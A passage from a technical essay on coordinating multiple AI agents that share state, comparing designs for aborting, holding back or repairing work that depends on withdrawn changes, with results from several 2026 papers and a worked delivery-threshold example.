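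*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) reports the opposite result. Two agents wrote a financial ledger program in a shared workspace where each could see the other's edits at once. An agent was supposed to claim a file before writing to it, and the system refused a second claim on the same file. A language model graded the programs from 0 to 1. These pairs averaged 0.669, compared with 0.544 for a single agent and 0.456 for two agents in separate workspaces. Pairs that shared a workspace without claims or instructions to cooperate scored 0.575.

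The separate workspaces in this test were a weak version of private branches, because when both agents wrote the same file, the later version replaced the earlier one instead of being merged with it. The agents also shared a goal and had ten minutes to reach it, and no reviewer could reject one agent's half. A dirty read does little harm if nobody aborts the writer, so letting agents see each other's edits is more attractive within one team's task than between tasks that different people may approve or reject separately.

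### Why a clean merge can combine incompatible decisions

Git merges text and reports a conflict when two branches change the same lines in different ways, but it doesn't record what either author read or assumed. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes between conflicts in the text, in the build and in the program's behavior. The last two can appear only after the text has merged cleanly.

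Mraz and colleagues give an example based on the Django task. One agent finds that no code uses a stored value, so it deletes the value's definition. Another agent sees the definition before it is deleted and adds code that uses the value. They edit different files, so the merge is clean, but the merged program uses a value that is no longer defined. This is write skew, the same pattern as the two withdrawals that overdrew a couple's accounts. Private branches can't prevent it, because neither agent read uncommitted work.

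Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, measured how often such combinations fail. They wrote pairs of requests that two developers might separately give to their agents. In complementary pairs, the two changes have to work together. For example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. The success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs were:

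| | Complementary | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |
| Two agents, able to exchange messages | 63% | 20% |
| Second agent starts from the first one's result | 77% | 54% |

Git usually reported a conflict in contradictory pairs when each agent's half worked alone, but it often reported none in complementary pairs. In 53% of those failures, the changes merged successfully but were inconsistent in a name, a function's inputs or outputs, or the form of the data.

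When the researchers gave each agent the tests for its own half of the contradictory pairs, the combined program still passed only 38% of the time, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests. A merge queue would catch more of these failures, but only where a test covers the point where the two changes disagree.

Handing the first agent's result to the second recovered most of the lost success at about the same cost as working in parallel. But when the second agent was shown the history of the first one's edits, it overwrote them in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15%. Judging by the transcripts, agents often mistook edits with another agent's name on them for failed attempts at their own task, but without the history they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it. A hand-off also makes the second agent's work depend on the first's. If the hand-off happens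 before review, a reviewer who rejects the first change may have to discard the second as well.

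## Readers that cannot be rolled back

If a reviewer rejects the first agent's change after a hand-off, the team can delete whatever the second agent built on it. But an engineer may also have seen the change and told a customer about it. Restoring the files to an earlier version does not undo what the engineer and the customer have learned.

### Output on a screen

The 1987 textbook by Bernstein and colleagues describes this problem for computer terminals. Suppose T1 records a $5,000 deposit and, before committing, shows a bank clerk the new balance of $5,200. The clerk types a credit limit of $2,600 into T2, which commits. Then the cheque bounces and T1 aborts. T2's limit depends on the cancelled deposit, but T2 received the figure from a keyboard, so the database has no record of the dependence. Its schedule is:

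w1[x] w2[y] c2 a1

T2 reads nothing here and the two transactions write different items, so the schedule is serializable and strict. The problem appears only if the schedule includes the clerk. Call the clerk P, the screen s and the keyboard k:

w1[x] w1[s] rP[s] wP[k] r2[k] w2[y] c2 a1

T2 has now read from the clerk, P, who read from T1, so the schedule is unrecoverable. The definitions still apply, but the database can't log or undo what the clerk concluded from the screen.

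The textbook treats this as partly the user's mistake, since nobody should trust a transaction's output until the system reports that the transaction has committed. The database can prevent the mistake by holding the output until then. This works well if a transaction collects all its input before it produces any output. But if the transaction displays something and then asks a question about it, the system has to release the output before the commit, because the user can't answer without seeing it.

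### When an agent asks how to proceed

An agent that shows someone a draft and asks what to do next is in the same position. Suppose an agent is changing the shop's price lookup from dollars to cents. It shows an engineer a sample invoice and asks whether to convert the website too. The engineer says yes, then emails the partner company, telling it to expect prices in cents. An hour later the tests fail and the team abandons the change. The agent's log contains the engineer's answer but not the email.

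Holding back the invoice would have made the question pointless. The agent could instead have asked about cents before changing anything, which meets the textbook's condition that input comes before output. But it can do this only for questions it foresees, and agents discover much of a task while doing it. The team could also decide on cents and commit that decision separately, so that the engineer's email would stay correct even if this attempt at the change failed.

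If the draft has to remain provisional, the system can store the engineer's answer with the exact version it was about. If the agent later redoes the work, the system can compare the new draft with the old one, and it needs to ask the engineer again only if they differ or if the reason for the abort affects the question.

### What "abort the reader" can mean

For readers outside the database, only part of an abort is possible:

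| Reader | What a system can undo | What may remain | What can still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Files and settings based on the withdrawn work | Memories, decisions, conversations | A notice with the corrected version |
| A language model | Its outputs, its context and often its cached state | Notes it saved elsewhere | A fresh context built from work that still stands |
| The outside world | Messages and payments not yet sent | Those already sent | A correction, refund or other compensation |

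### Models that have read an abandoned branch

A language model seems the easiest of these readers to reset, because an application can delete the abandoned work from its context, but some designs keep that work there. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's files and databases to an earlier point but leaves its context unchanged, so the context still records what the agent tried. *Quine* (2026) argues for the same separation, which it calls "rollback without amnesia".

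An agent that remembers its own failed attempt is less likely to repeat it. It gains less from keeping someone else's withdrawn work that it has only read, and it then has to reason around statements that no longer hold. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested nine open models on statements that a later sentence corrected. In eight of the models, the old value kept influencing later predictions.

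Models can also overreact to a withdrawal, as Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found with ten open-weight models. In their simplest test, the model must pick the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has both. The user then withdraws B's priority and asks again. B is still the right choice because of the score, but many models dropped B:

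| After the withdrawal | Correct when answering directly | Correct when giving a brief reason first |
|---|---|---|
| The answer should stay the same | 46.7% | 74.5% |
| The answer should change | 93.1% | 91.8% |

Before the withdrawal, the models had answered every question correctly. In a follow-up, Park and colleagues added instructions telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence. In cases where the answer should stay the same, this raised direct accuracy by only about three percentage points, averaged over four kinds of test. Training on similar examples helped much more, but the gains carried over poorly to other kinds of problem. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so today's strongest models may do better.

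After learning that prices will stay in dollars, an agent might undo too little and leave one division by 100 in the invoice program, or undo too much and remove a rounding fix that the program needs anyway. Checking for leftover traces of the withdrawn change would catch only the first mistake.

Deleting text from the context may not remove its influence either. Many systems save time by caching a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found that these results include conclusions drawn from earlier facts, and that the model stores each conclusion with text that comes after the fact. In one test, a policy allowed customers to cancel an order only while it was pending, and the order's status then changed to shipped. When Li updated the cached results for the status alone, the models still decided as if the order were pending,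 unless they reasoned in writing first. Recomputing the results for all the text that followed the status corrected the decision.

In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that cached state from an aborted branch could still influence a model's decisions after the application had removed the branch's text. Restoring the committed cache removed this influence. An abort therefore has to roll back the cache as well as the visible conversation. An application that can't control the cache can start a new session from the committed text.

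A fresh context can still include a short note that an approach failed and why, because that remains true after the failed work is withdrawn. If the old context has to stay, the wording of the correction matters. In Li's tests, adding a line with the new value was enough to bring the probability of the right decision close to 1. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered it to 0.81.

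### How rarely systems support rollback

A fresh context doesn't help if the agent saved its conclusion in a long-term memory that later sessions read. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep state from one task to the next, and found that a deleted fact often remains in summaries the system made earlier. If a summary has also dropped its sources, nobody can tell which of its statements came from the withdrawn work.

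Of the 435 works, 269 dealt with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it, but only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback. No work from before 2025 did, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. The 27 works cover three different operations: restoring the agent's own stored state, compensating for a partly finished workflow, and, more rarely, undoing an effect on the outside world. The survey found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded or how much overhead it added.

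These figures describe research, and Ding and colleagues say their collection maps the field without covering all of it. They also looked at the public documentation of several commercial assistants. Users can usually view and delete saved memories, but the documentation rarely describes a way to trace which memories came from a deleted one, or to undo an outside action that a memory influenced.

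### Emails and payments

*L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that can rewind an agent to an earlier turn and restore the files it changed. The runtime can't undo a web request or a code change sent to another machine. The safest course is to hold such actions until commit, as the textbook recommends for terminals, and some agent runtimes do this. Once an email or payment has gone out, the system can only compensate for it, as in a saga.

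Rolling back the agent can also repeat the outside action. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $400 and then crashes, and the system restores it to a point before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again. Gray's method of numbering messages may not catch the duplicate if the system derives each number from the message's wording, because the restored agent may word its second request slightly differently. The receiver will then treat the request as new. Ding and colleagues point to research that addresses this problem by recording each irreversible action and, after a restore, returning the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

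### Telling people what has changed

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an undo system for an email server whose users had already read their mail. Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and notices a day later. The system restores the server to its state before the error, the operator fixes the filter, and the system replays everything that users and senders did in the meantime.

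After the replay, some mailboxes will differ from what their owners remember. Most of the differences are improvements, so the system reports only those that contradict something a user has already seen. It stores a short fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares this with the result of the replay. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system usually puts an apology and an explanation in the mailbox. It doesn't explain messages that newly appear, because the user's email program typically hides the change by sorting them among the others.

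The system also has to deal with what users did after reading. If a user deleted a message because of what it said, and the replay changed its contents, the system can't determine whether the user would still want to delete it. So it typically cancels later actions that would destroy or overwrite data, notifies the user, and leaves the decision to them. This resembles a cascading abort in which a person reruns the final step.

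Brown and Patterson also found a way to defer output while keeping senders informed. When their server can't deliver a message, it immediately notifies the sender that the attempt failed and that it will keep trying. It sends the final rejection later, typically after four hours. If the operator fixes the fault before then, the message goes through. Once the final rejection has gone out, the system won't deliver the message in a replay, because the sender may already have acted on the rejection.

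A team could treat an agent's drafts similarly. The system would record which version each person opened and, if the team withdrew the draft, send those people a notice of what had changed. In the invoice example, the notice would remind the engineer to write to the partner company again. The record would be incomplete because it would not show who took in the draft's contents or described them to a colleague. Brown and Patterson believed that users would accept changes if the system explained them well enough, but they evaluated the system's speed and storage, not how users reacted.

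### Do people heed provisional marks and retractions?

There is little direct evidence on whether people heed such marks on the work of AI agents, but hospitals offer a useful comparison. Trainee radiologists often issue provisional reports on scans overnight, and emergency doctors use them to treat patients until a senior radiologist issues the final report. According to *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, published studies have found that 2.0% to 15.1% of trainees' provisional CT reports differ from the final ones, though many of the differences don't affect care.

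*Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013) covers corrections to trainees' provisional reports at a Toronto hospital. Over six months and about 18,000 images, emergency doctors logged 28 corrections that they considered clinically significant. The corrections came an average of 8.6 hours after the provisional report, and by then 19 of the 28 patients had left. The doctors reached every patient by telephone. Sixteen corrections had a major effect on care, such as admission or surgery, but the doctors believed that none of the errors had changed a patient's long-term outcome. The true number of corrections was probably higher, because busy doctors had to log the cases themselves.

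Doctors acted on these reports while they were still provisional, as intended, because many emergency patients can't wait until morning. The procedure around the provisional mark protected patients. A senior radiologist checked every report and had to pass on any correction, and the hospital had a telephone number for each patient. Friedman and colleagues recommend confirming the number before a patient leaves and warning the patient that the hospital may call within 24 to 36 hours. A "draft" label on an agent's work offers much less protection if nobody has scheduled a review or kept a list of readers.

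A shorter provisional period would also give people less time to act on a mistake before it is corrected. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* found that patients called back after a late final report were more likely to need admission. The finding is only an association, but the study recommends finalising reports sooner.

When a scientific journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice but usually leaves readers to find it. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. The others may have come from authors who didn't know about it, since the rate is much higher for notorious papers. It cites a study of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, in which 71.7% of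 citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction.

Marking a retracted paper more prominently may not be enough to stop people from citing it. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* compared retracted papers with and without the word "retraction" in their titles. The median paper in each group received one citation after retraction, but with so few citations, a modest effect would be hard to detect.

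Timing is part of the problem. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* covers a study of questionable clinical trials in which editors' notices had little measurable effect on citations. The notices appeared an average of five years after the papers, and citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, so the papers had already had most of their influence by the time a typical notice appeared.

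Journals could write to authors who have cited a retracted paper, since their names are public. But the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot*, a page about a randomised trial of such emails, reports that people had considered this too difficult to attempt. A system that already logs who opens each draft could notify its readers more easily.

Even people who receive a correction may not fully discard what they first read. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read that a waterworks closed because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. The report later withdraws the accusation, but participants still tend to blame the company. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction usually reduces reliance on false information,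 but often not to the level of people who never saw it.

Warning people beforehand doesn't reliably prevent this. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* cites experiments in which the effect persisted despite a warning, and even when people remembered the correction. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that a more thorough preparation, called inoculation, reduced the effect. These experiments mostly use invented news stories, so the effect may be weaker for an engineer who has a practical reason to get a price right.

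The kind of information may matter too. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence that withdrawn claims continue to affect people's impressions of others. This may be because a claim persists mainly when it fits with everything else a person has read, for example by explaining an event. If so, an agent's mistaken diagnosis of why a server failed may be harder to retract than a wrong price. A notice could ask readers to reply with what they did because of the diagnosis, so that the team can correct those actions even if readers still half believe the diagnosis.

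## Undoing agent work that other agents have used

When people are notified that work has been withdrawn, they have to correct whatever they did with it themselves. When the readers are agents, the system that runs them can stop them, restart them or decide which values they see. Researchers published three approaches in 2026. The system can abort every agent that read the withdrawn work. It can hold back each agent's changes until the decision to keep them is final. Or it can let all the agents continue, tell the readers what has changed and rely on them to repair their own work.

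An example helps to compare these. At 10:00, agent A edits a shop's shared settings and lowers the minimum order for free delivery from $50 to $30. At 10:10, agent B reads the setting and spends 20 minutes rewriting the website's delivery page, which states the minimum in one line. At 10:20, agent C reads the setting and checks that a $55 gift set qualifies. By 10:35, it has drafted an email to 5,000 customers saying that the set ships free. At 11:00, a manager decides that the minimum should go back to $50. One line of B's page is now wrong, but C's email is still true because $55 is above both minimums.

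### Aborting every reader

Sajjad Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* follows the textbook. In its model, introduced earlier, each agent operation reads shared values, generates text and writes its results, carrying a record of the operations it depends on. Khan's runtime (the program that carries out the agents' reads and writes) lets an operation publish its results only if the values it read are still current and no operation on its record has aborted. If someone later retracts an operation, the runtime aborts every operation whose record includes it.

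Khan calls publishing a result "committing" it, but the runtime can still abort the operation afterwards, so it isn't a commit in the database sense. The runtime therefore avoids the dilemma of the credit-limit schedule, in which the system had promised to keep T2 before T1 aborted. But Khan's rules have no later step that makes a result final, so a customer or another company never gets a promise that the result will stand.

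In the delivery case, the runtime aborts B and C along with A, and the team runs B and C again. B repeats 20 minutes of work to change one line, and C writes the same email a second time.

Khan tested the runtime with a planner, an executor and a supervisor. The planner wrote a one-line plan for dealing with a support ticket, the executor read the plan and produced a result, and the supervisor decided whether to retract the plan. There were 200 sessions with each of three models:

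| Model | Plans retracted | Executor results kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 200 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31 | 169 |
| Llama 3.2 | 89 | 111 |

Without cascading aborts, all 120 retracted plans left behind a result that depended on them. With the runtime, none did, and 80% of the executors' results survived. These numbers follow directly from the set-up, because each plan had exactly one reader and so each retraction removed one result. Khan replayed recorded sessions through the runtime, so no executor had to stop or restart. The differences between models are more informative. One supervisor retracted nothing and another retracted almost half the plans, so the choice of supervisor can determine how much work a cascade destroys.

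The better evidence that the runtime works is a computer-checked proof that it can never reach a state in which a surviving operation depends on an aborted one. The proof assumes that the runtime handles one step at a time, and it covers only the shared store.

Khan reported how many tokens it takes to enforce a weaker guarantee, but not how many cascades use. The weaker guarantee is that no agent may publish work based on a value that another agent overwrote while the first was generating. Checking for this at the end, and rerunning the agent if necessary, used about 8% more tokens on one of three workloads, with no clear increase on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both maximums came from a workload in which three agents handled a ticket in turn, and locking added almost no tokens on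 the other two.

In a further test, many agents competed for the same values, and each abort required slightly more than one repeated generation. If the same holds for cascades, retracting a value with two dependents would require about two extra generations. In the earlier growth model, a writer that stayed open for fifteen minutes had 19 dependents on average, so retracting its value would require about 20.

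### When the reader would have done the same anyway

Khan's model also assumes that generation is deterministic, so an agent that reads the same values always produces the same output. Real agents don't behave this way. The proof doesn't need the assumption, because a retracted operation stays on the reader's record whatever the reader wrote. The assumption does matter for determining whether a bad value made any difference to the reader.

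To measure this, Khan gave agents the same context twice, changing only the shared value they had read, and compared their decisions. When agents assigned a priority to a ticket, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. Khan then took stale reads from recorded sessions, in all of which the agent had found an empty entry that another agent filled in later:

| Agent's role | Decision changed |
|---|---|
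| Reviewer assessing a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor writing a definition | 0 of 100 |

These values were out of date, not retracted, but the same reasoning applies. Aborting would have been right every time for the reviewer and would have achieved nothing for the editor. Khan suggests that a system could consider the agent's role before acting on a stale read. Such a role-based estimate would save work, but the proof's guarantee would not cover it.

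Cascading aborts also can't undo effects outside the shared store. If C sent its email at 10:35, aborting C at 11:00 would not recall it, and the rerun would send 5,000 customers the same offer again. According to Khan, a cascade has to abort the dependents before they act on the outside world, which is possible only if something delays those actions.

Where outside actions can be reversed, the system needs to know the order in which they happened, and an agent's transcript may list them in the wrong order. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, starts all the tool calls from one model turn at the same time. Khan gave models a task with five steps that had to run in order, from creating a database to sending it live traffic. In 24 of the 33 turns with several calls, the effects happened in a different order from the one the model gave, but the transcript still listed the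 results in the model's order. A system that worked backwards through the transcript would therefore undo the steps in the wrong order. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem. Khan simulated the tools' delays, so the result does not estimate how often this happens in real deployments.

### Holding effects until commit

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, try to keep other agents from using work that may still be withdrawn. Atomix stands between the agents and their tools, and treats each action according to whether the system can delay it or reverse it:

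| Kind of effect | Examples | Before commit | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Local files, data in memory | Atomix holds it back | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible | Database writes, refundable bookings | It happens at once | Atomix compensates for it |
| Irreversible | Emails, money transfers | Atomix holds it back and tells the agent it is queued | Atomix discards it |

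An agent might book a flight, a hotel and a car, then email the customer. The bookings go through at once because the agent needs the real confirmations to continue, but Atomix holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings, latest first, and never sends the email.

A transaction can commit only when it is complete and no earlier work on the same resources is still to come. To enforce this, Atomix numbers the transactions and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource. The frontier reaches e only after every transaction numbered below e that touches the resource has committed or aborted. Transaction e can commit once the frontier of every resource it read or changed has reached e. If an earlier transaction has meanwhile committed a change to something e read, Atomix aborts e and runs it again.

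Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a shop's customers. They made tool calls fail at random, sometimes after the tool had already acted but before the agent received the answer. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. The results for GPT-4.1 on 30 tasks were:

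| Method | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods | 23–40% | 0–7% |

Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state and repeats the steps since then. At the higher failure rate, it succeeded on 16 tasks and Atomix on 17, a difference that could be due to chance. So could the difference in a larger comparison of 114 runs at the lower rate, 59% against 54%. Atomix's lead over the other methods depended on how the failures were spread. When they came in bursts of three, at an average rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded on 20 of 30 tasks and agents with no protection on 18.

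Atomix and checkpoint replay differ more clearly on actions that nobody can take back. The researchers set up 500 attempts to send an email from a transaction that should not have been allowed to send it:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool misclassified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two other methods also stopped every invalid one, but only after the researchers wrote special handling for the email tool. Atomix needs less code for each tool, about 17 lines compared with 30 to 50, but that code has to be correct. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 60% of the invalid emails went out. A similar risk arises if a tool's code omits a resource the tool touches.

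### Who can still see an uncommitted effect

Holding back bufferable and irreversible effects makes the schedule cascadeless for those effects, since nobody can read them before they commit. But Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a provider, and anyone else outside Atomix, sees a reversible effect as soon as it happens. A hotel may turn away another guest because of a booking that Atomix cancels a minute later, and the cancellation doesn't bring that guest back. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this because an ordinary booking service offers no way to make a reservation that nobody else can see.

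The Atomix paper states that among agents that all work through Atomix, none can commit on the basis of a dirty read. The published pseudocode appears to leave a gap. It detects an outdated read by comparing version numbers, but a resource's number rises only when a write to it commits. Suppose the shop's settings are in an outside service, so A's change is a reversible effect and happens immediately. B reads the new price, $30, and waits for A to finish. A then aborts, and the compensation restores $50 without raising the version number. B passes the check and commits a page showing $30. The prototype may catch this some other way. Raising the number after an abort as well would close the gap.

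If the settings are in a local file, Atomix can handle the delivery case by buffering A's change. B and C both read $50 and finish their work, but must wait for A before they commit. Atomix lets a team add its own check before a commit, which here could be the manager's approval. When the manager says no at 11:00, Atomix discards A's change, and the page and the email go out with the right figure. If the manager had said yes, B and C would both have read an outdated value, and Atomix would have restarted both, even though C's email is true at either threshold.

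Waiting for approval also conflicts with how Mohammadi and colleagues expect people to use Atomix. They recommend short transactions, typically one phase in which an agent reads, plans and acts, because an open transaction delays every later one that touches the same resources. A transaction this short will usually commit long before a reviewer sees the work, and Atomix treats a commit as final.

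Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, hold back the whole task's effects instead. The agent's changes to local files go into a private copy that only the task can read, and its messages go into an outbox. Cordon examines the task as a whole before releasing anything. Its main purpose is security. For example, an agent might read a log containing a password, summarise the log and post the summary to a chat channel, and each step would look harmless by itself. In 45 risky workflows built for the test, Cordon stopped all of them before they took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

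A private copy suits work that someone may withdraw, because other agents can't read it. But Chen and colleagues tested rollback on only five failed runs, and their timings don't include the wait for approval, which is the main drawback of holding work for a reviewer.

### Letting readers repair their own work

CoAgent, the system by Lyu and colleagues that tells an agent when someone has changed a value it read, avoids most of this waiting. But a notice alone isn't enough. Suppose x and y are both 64. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other y to half of x. Both read 64 and write 32. Each is then notified that the value it read has changed, and writes 16. That triggers two more notices, and so on without end.

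CoAgent prevents this by giving the agents a fixed order when they start. If the first agent is the one that sets x, it sets x to 32 and never hears about y. The second learns that x is 32, sets y to 16 and stops. This is the result of running them one after the other. The full rules are:

1. When an agent reads an item, it gets the value left by itself and the agents before it in the order. Writes by later agents don't count.
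2. Writes take effect at once. If an earlier agent's write arrives late, the system undoes any later agents' writes that stand in its way, applies the late one, and puts the others back in order.
3. When an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides what to repair. Notices never go from later agents to earlier ones.
4. An action that can't be reversed, such as an email, waits until every earlier agent has committed.

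To make the second rule possible, each tool saves what it will need to undo a change before making it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the outcome is the same as running the agents one at a time in the fixed order, given three assumptions. Each agent would succeed if it ran alone, every action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and changes, and a notified agent correctly works out which of its actions the change affects. The researchers compared CoAgent with the alternatives on the ten colliding pairs of tasks described earlier:

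| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of runs correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | About 5% fewer correct runs than one at a time |
| Locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 times | 0.95 aborts per run, 1.83 times the tokens |

Two agents working in parallel take as long as the slower one, so the largest possible speedup here was about 1.5. CoAgent achieved most of that speedup with 1.15 times the tokens. Locking did badly because the agents began by reading widely, and each then tried to change something the other had locked. In the test where an agent copied a faulty software image, CoAgent finished in 32.8 seconds. Agents with no coordination finished one second sooner but left the fault in the copy. Locking took 53.1 seconds and abort-and-retry took 63.7.

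The researchers designed the pairs to conflict, so locking would do better on tasks that rarely touch the same things. The 5% shortfall came from the five misjudged notices. Stronger models may do better, but a system that relies on the reader's judgement has no other check to catch such a mistake.

### Where the withdrawal falls in the order

CoAgent's proof covers agents that overwrite each other's values. It does not cover a manager rejecting an agent's finished work, so a team would have to represent the rejection as a write, and it matters which agent makes that write.

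Suppose the order is A, B, C. If A is still open at 11:00 and restores the threshold itself, the system notifies B and C. B changes one line. C sees that $55 still qualifies and leaves its email unchanged. The email has not gone out yet because it is waiting for A and B to commit.

Now suppose that A has committed and the manager starts a new agent, D, to restore the threshold. D comes last in the order, and notices go only to later agents, so B and C are not notified of the change and the delivery page keeps the wrong figure. This outcome follows CoAgent's rules, and the result is the same as running A, B, C and D in turn. The schedule with the bounced cheque was likewise serializable after a compensating transaction had reversed the deposit.

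### Rechecking the reasons for a decision

Aborting every reader wastes C's work, and asking C to judge for itself risks a mistake. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a third way to decide, a system called ATR. (This is a different Lyu from the CoAgent author.) While an action is still pending, ATR records the conditions that justify it. When a value changes, ATR rechecks only the conditions that depend on that value.

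Their example is an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective item, under a limit of £100, and then waits for approval. Several things might change during the wait:

| Change | What ATR does |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Updates the name |
| The refund limit falls to £90 | Keeps the refund |
| The item turns out not to be defective | Sends the agent back to plan again |
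| The refund limit falls to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker pays the refund | Blocks the refund |

ATR can tell the five changes apart because a program can evaluate conditions such as "80 is no more than the limit" without calling a language model. A check that looked only at version numbers would treat all five alike.

The data could still change between the check and the payment. ATR therefore passes the versions it checked to the payment system, which must refuse the payment if any of them has changed. This works only if the payment system has access to all the relevant data. If it holds the order but not the refund limit, the limit could fall after the check and the refund would still go through. The guarantee also requires the recorded conditions to be complete and the code that checks them to be correct.

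In the tests, ATR gave the expected answer in all 210,000 runs. A method that restarts after every version change did so in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless. But the runs repeated only 15 different cases and used no language model, and developers had written both the conditions and the expected answers. The tests therefore show that ATR applies its rules correctly and quickly, but they leave open the difficult part, which is whether an agent or a busy developer would remember to record every condition that matters.

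For C's email, the condition would be that the gift set costs at least as much as the threshold. This holds at $50, so ATR would keep the email. For B's page, the condition would be that the figure on the page equals the threshold. This fails, so B would have to plan again. A team could use such conditions with any of the three designs, for example to let Khan's runtime leave C alone, or to check B's repair under CoAgent. They help only while the action is pending, because ATR can't hold back a page that is already live or an email that has been sent.

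### The withdrawn threshold under each design

How soon the delivery page is ready depends on what the manager decides. Suppose B needs 20 minutes to redo the page and one minute to repair a line, that Atomix buffers A's change, and that A stays open until the manager's decision:

| Design | Page ready if the manager withdraws the change | Page ready if the manager approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the readers (Khan) | 11:20 | 10:30 |
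| Hold effects until commit (Atomix) | 11:00 | 11:20 |
| Notify and repair (CoAgent) | 11:01 | 10:30 |

On these figures, aborting the readers is faster on average than holding effects unless the manager withdraws more than about 71% of changes. If managers rejected 29%, as maintainers did with agents' pull requests on GitHub, the page would be ready at about 10:45 on average with Khan's runtime, 11:14 with Atomix and 10:39 with CoAgent.

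The two faster designs save that time by publishing the page before the manager decides. If the manager then withdraws the change, customers could have read a false promise for half an hour. Someone who placed a $35 order because of it has a fair complaint that neither an abort nor a repair settles. The email carries a greater risk. If the gift set had cost $40, Khan's runtime would have sent 5,000 people an offer that the shop then withdrew, while Atomix and CoAgent would still have been holding the email at 11:00.

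Khan's runtime also fails when a read is missing from its records. If B had told C the new threshold in a chat message, C would never have opened the settings, and the cascade would have missed C. The broader footprints that Mraz and colleagues propose would cover some of these cases but cause more aborts.

Atomix works poorly when the decision is slow. Reviewers who rejected agents' performance fixes typically took about a day. If A's change waited that long, so would every later transaction that had read the shop's settings, including ones that needed a different line in the file. The team could let A commit sooner, but then Atomix could not help if the manager rejected the change.

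CoAgent depends on both B and C understanding the notice. At the error rate in its tests, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them would get it wrong. An agent that judges the notice correctly still has the old figure in its context, where it may affect later steps.

The designs can be combined, and CoAgent already uses part of the second one by holding emails back. For the delivery case, a team could hold the email until the manager decides, notify B about the page, and then check automatically that the page and the settings give the same figure. The system would abort and rerun B only if the check failed, which saves time whenever B's judgement is right. This works because the condition is easy to write down. If B had used the threshold to redesign the shop's whole pricing plan, no simple check could show whether the repair was complete.

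None of this helps much if the manager changes the threshold back a week later. By then, Atomix and CoAgent treat the work as final, and CoAgent has deleted the data it would need to undo it. Khan's runtime could still abort B and C, but it would also have to abort everyone who had since read the delivery page, and anyone who had read their work. The team would do better to compensate by restoring the threshold with a new change and correcting whatever depended on the earlier change. All three systems record what each agent reads while they run. If the team has kept that record, it can look up B and C instead of searching the whole website for leftover mentions of $30.
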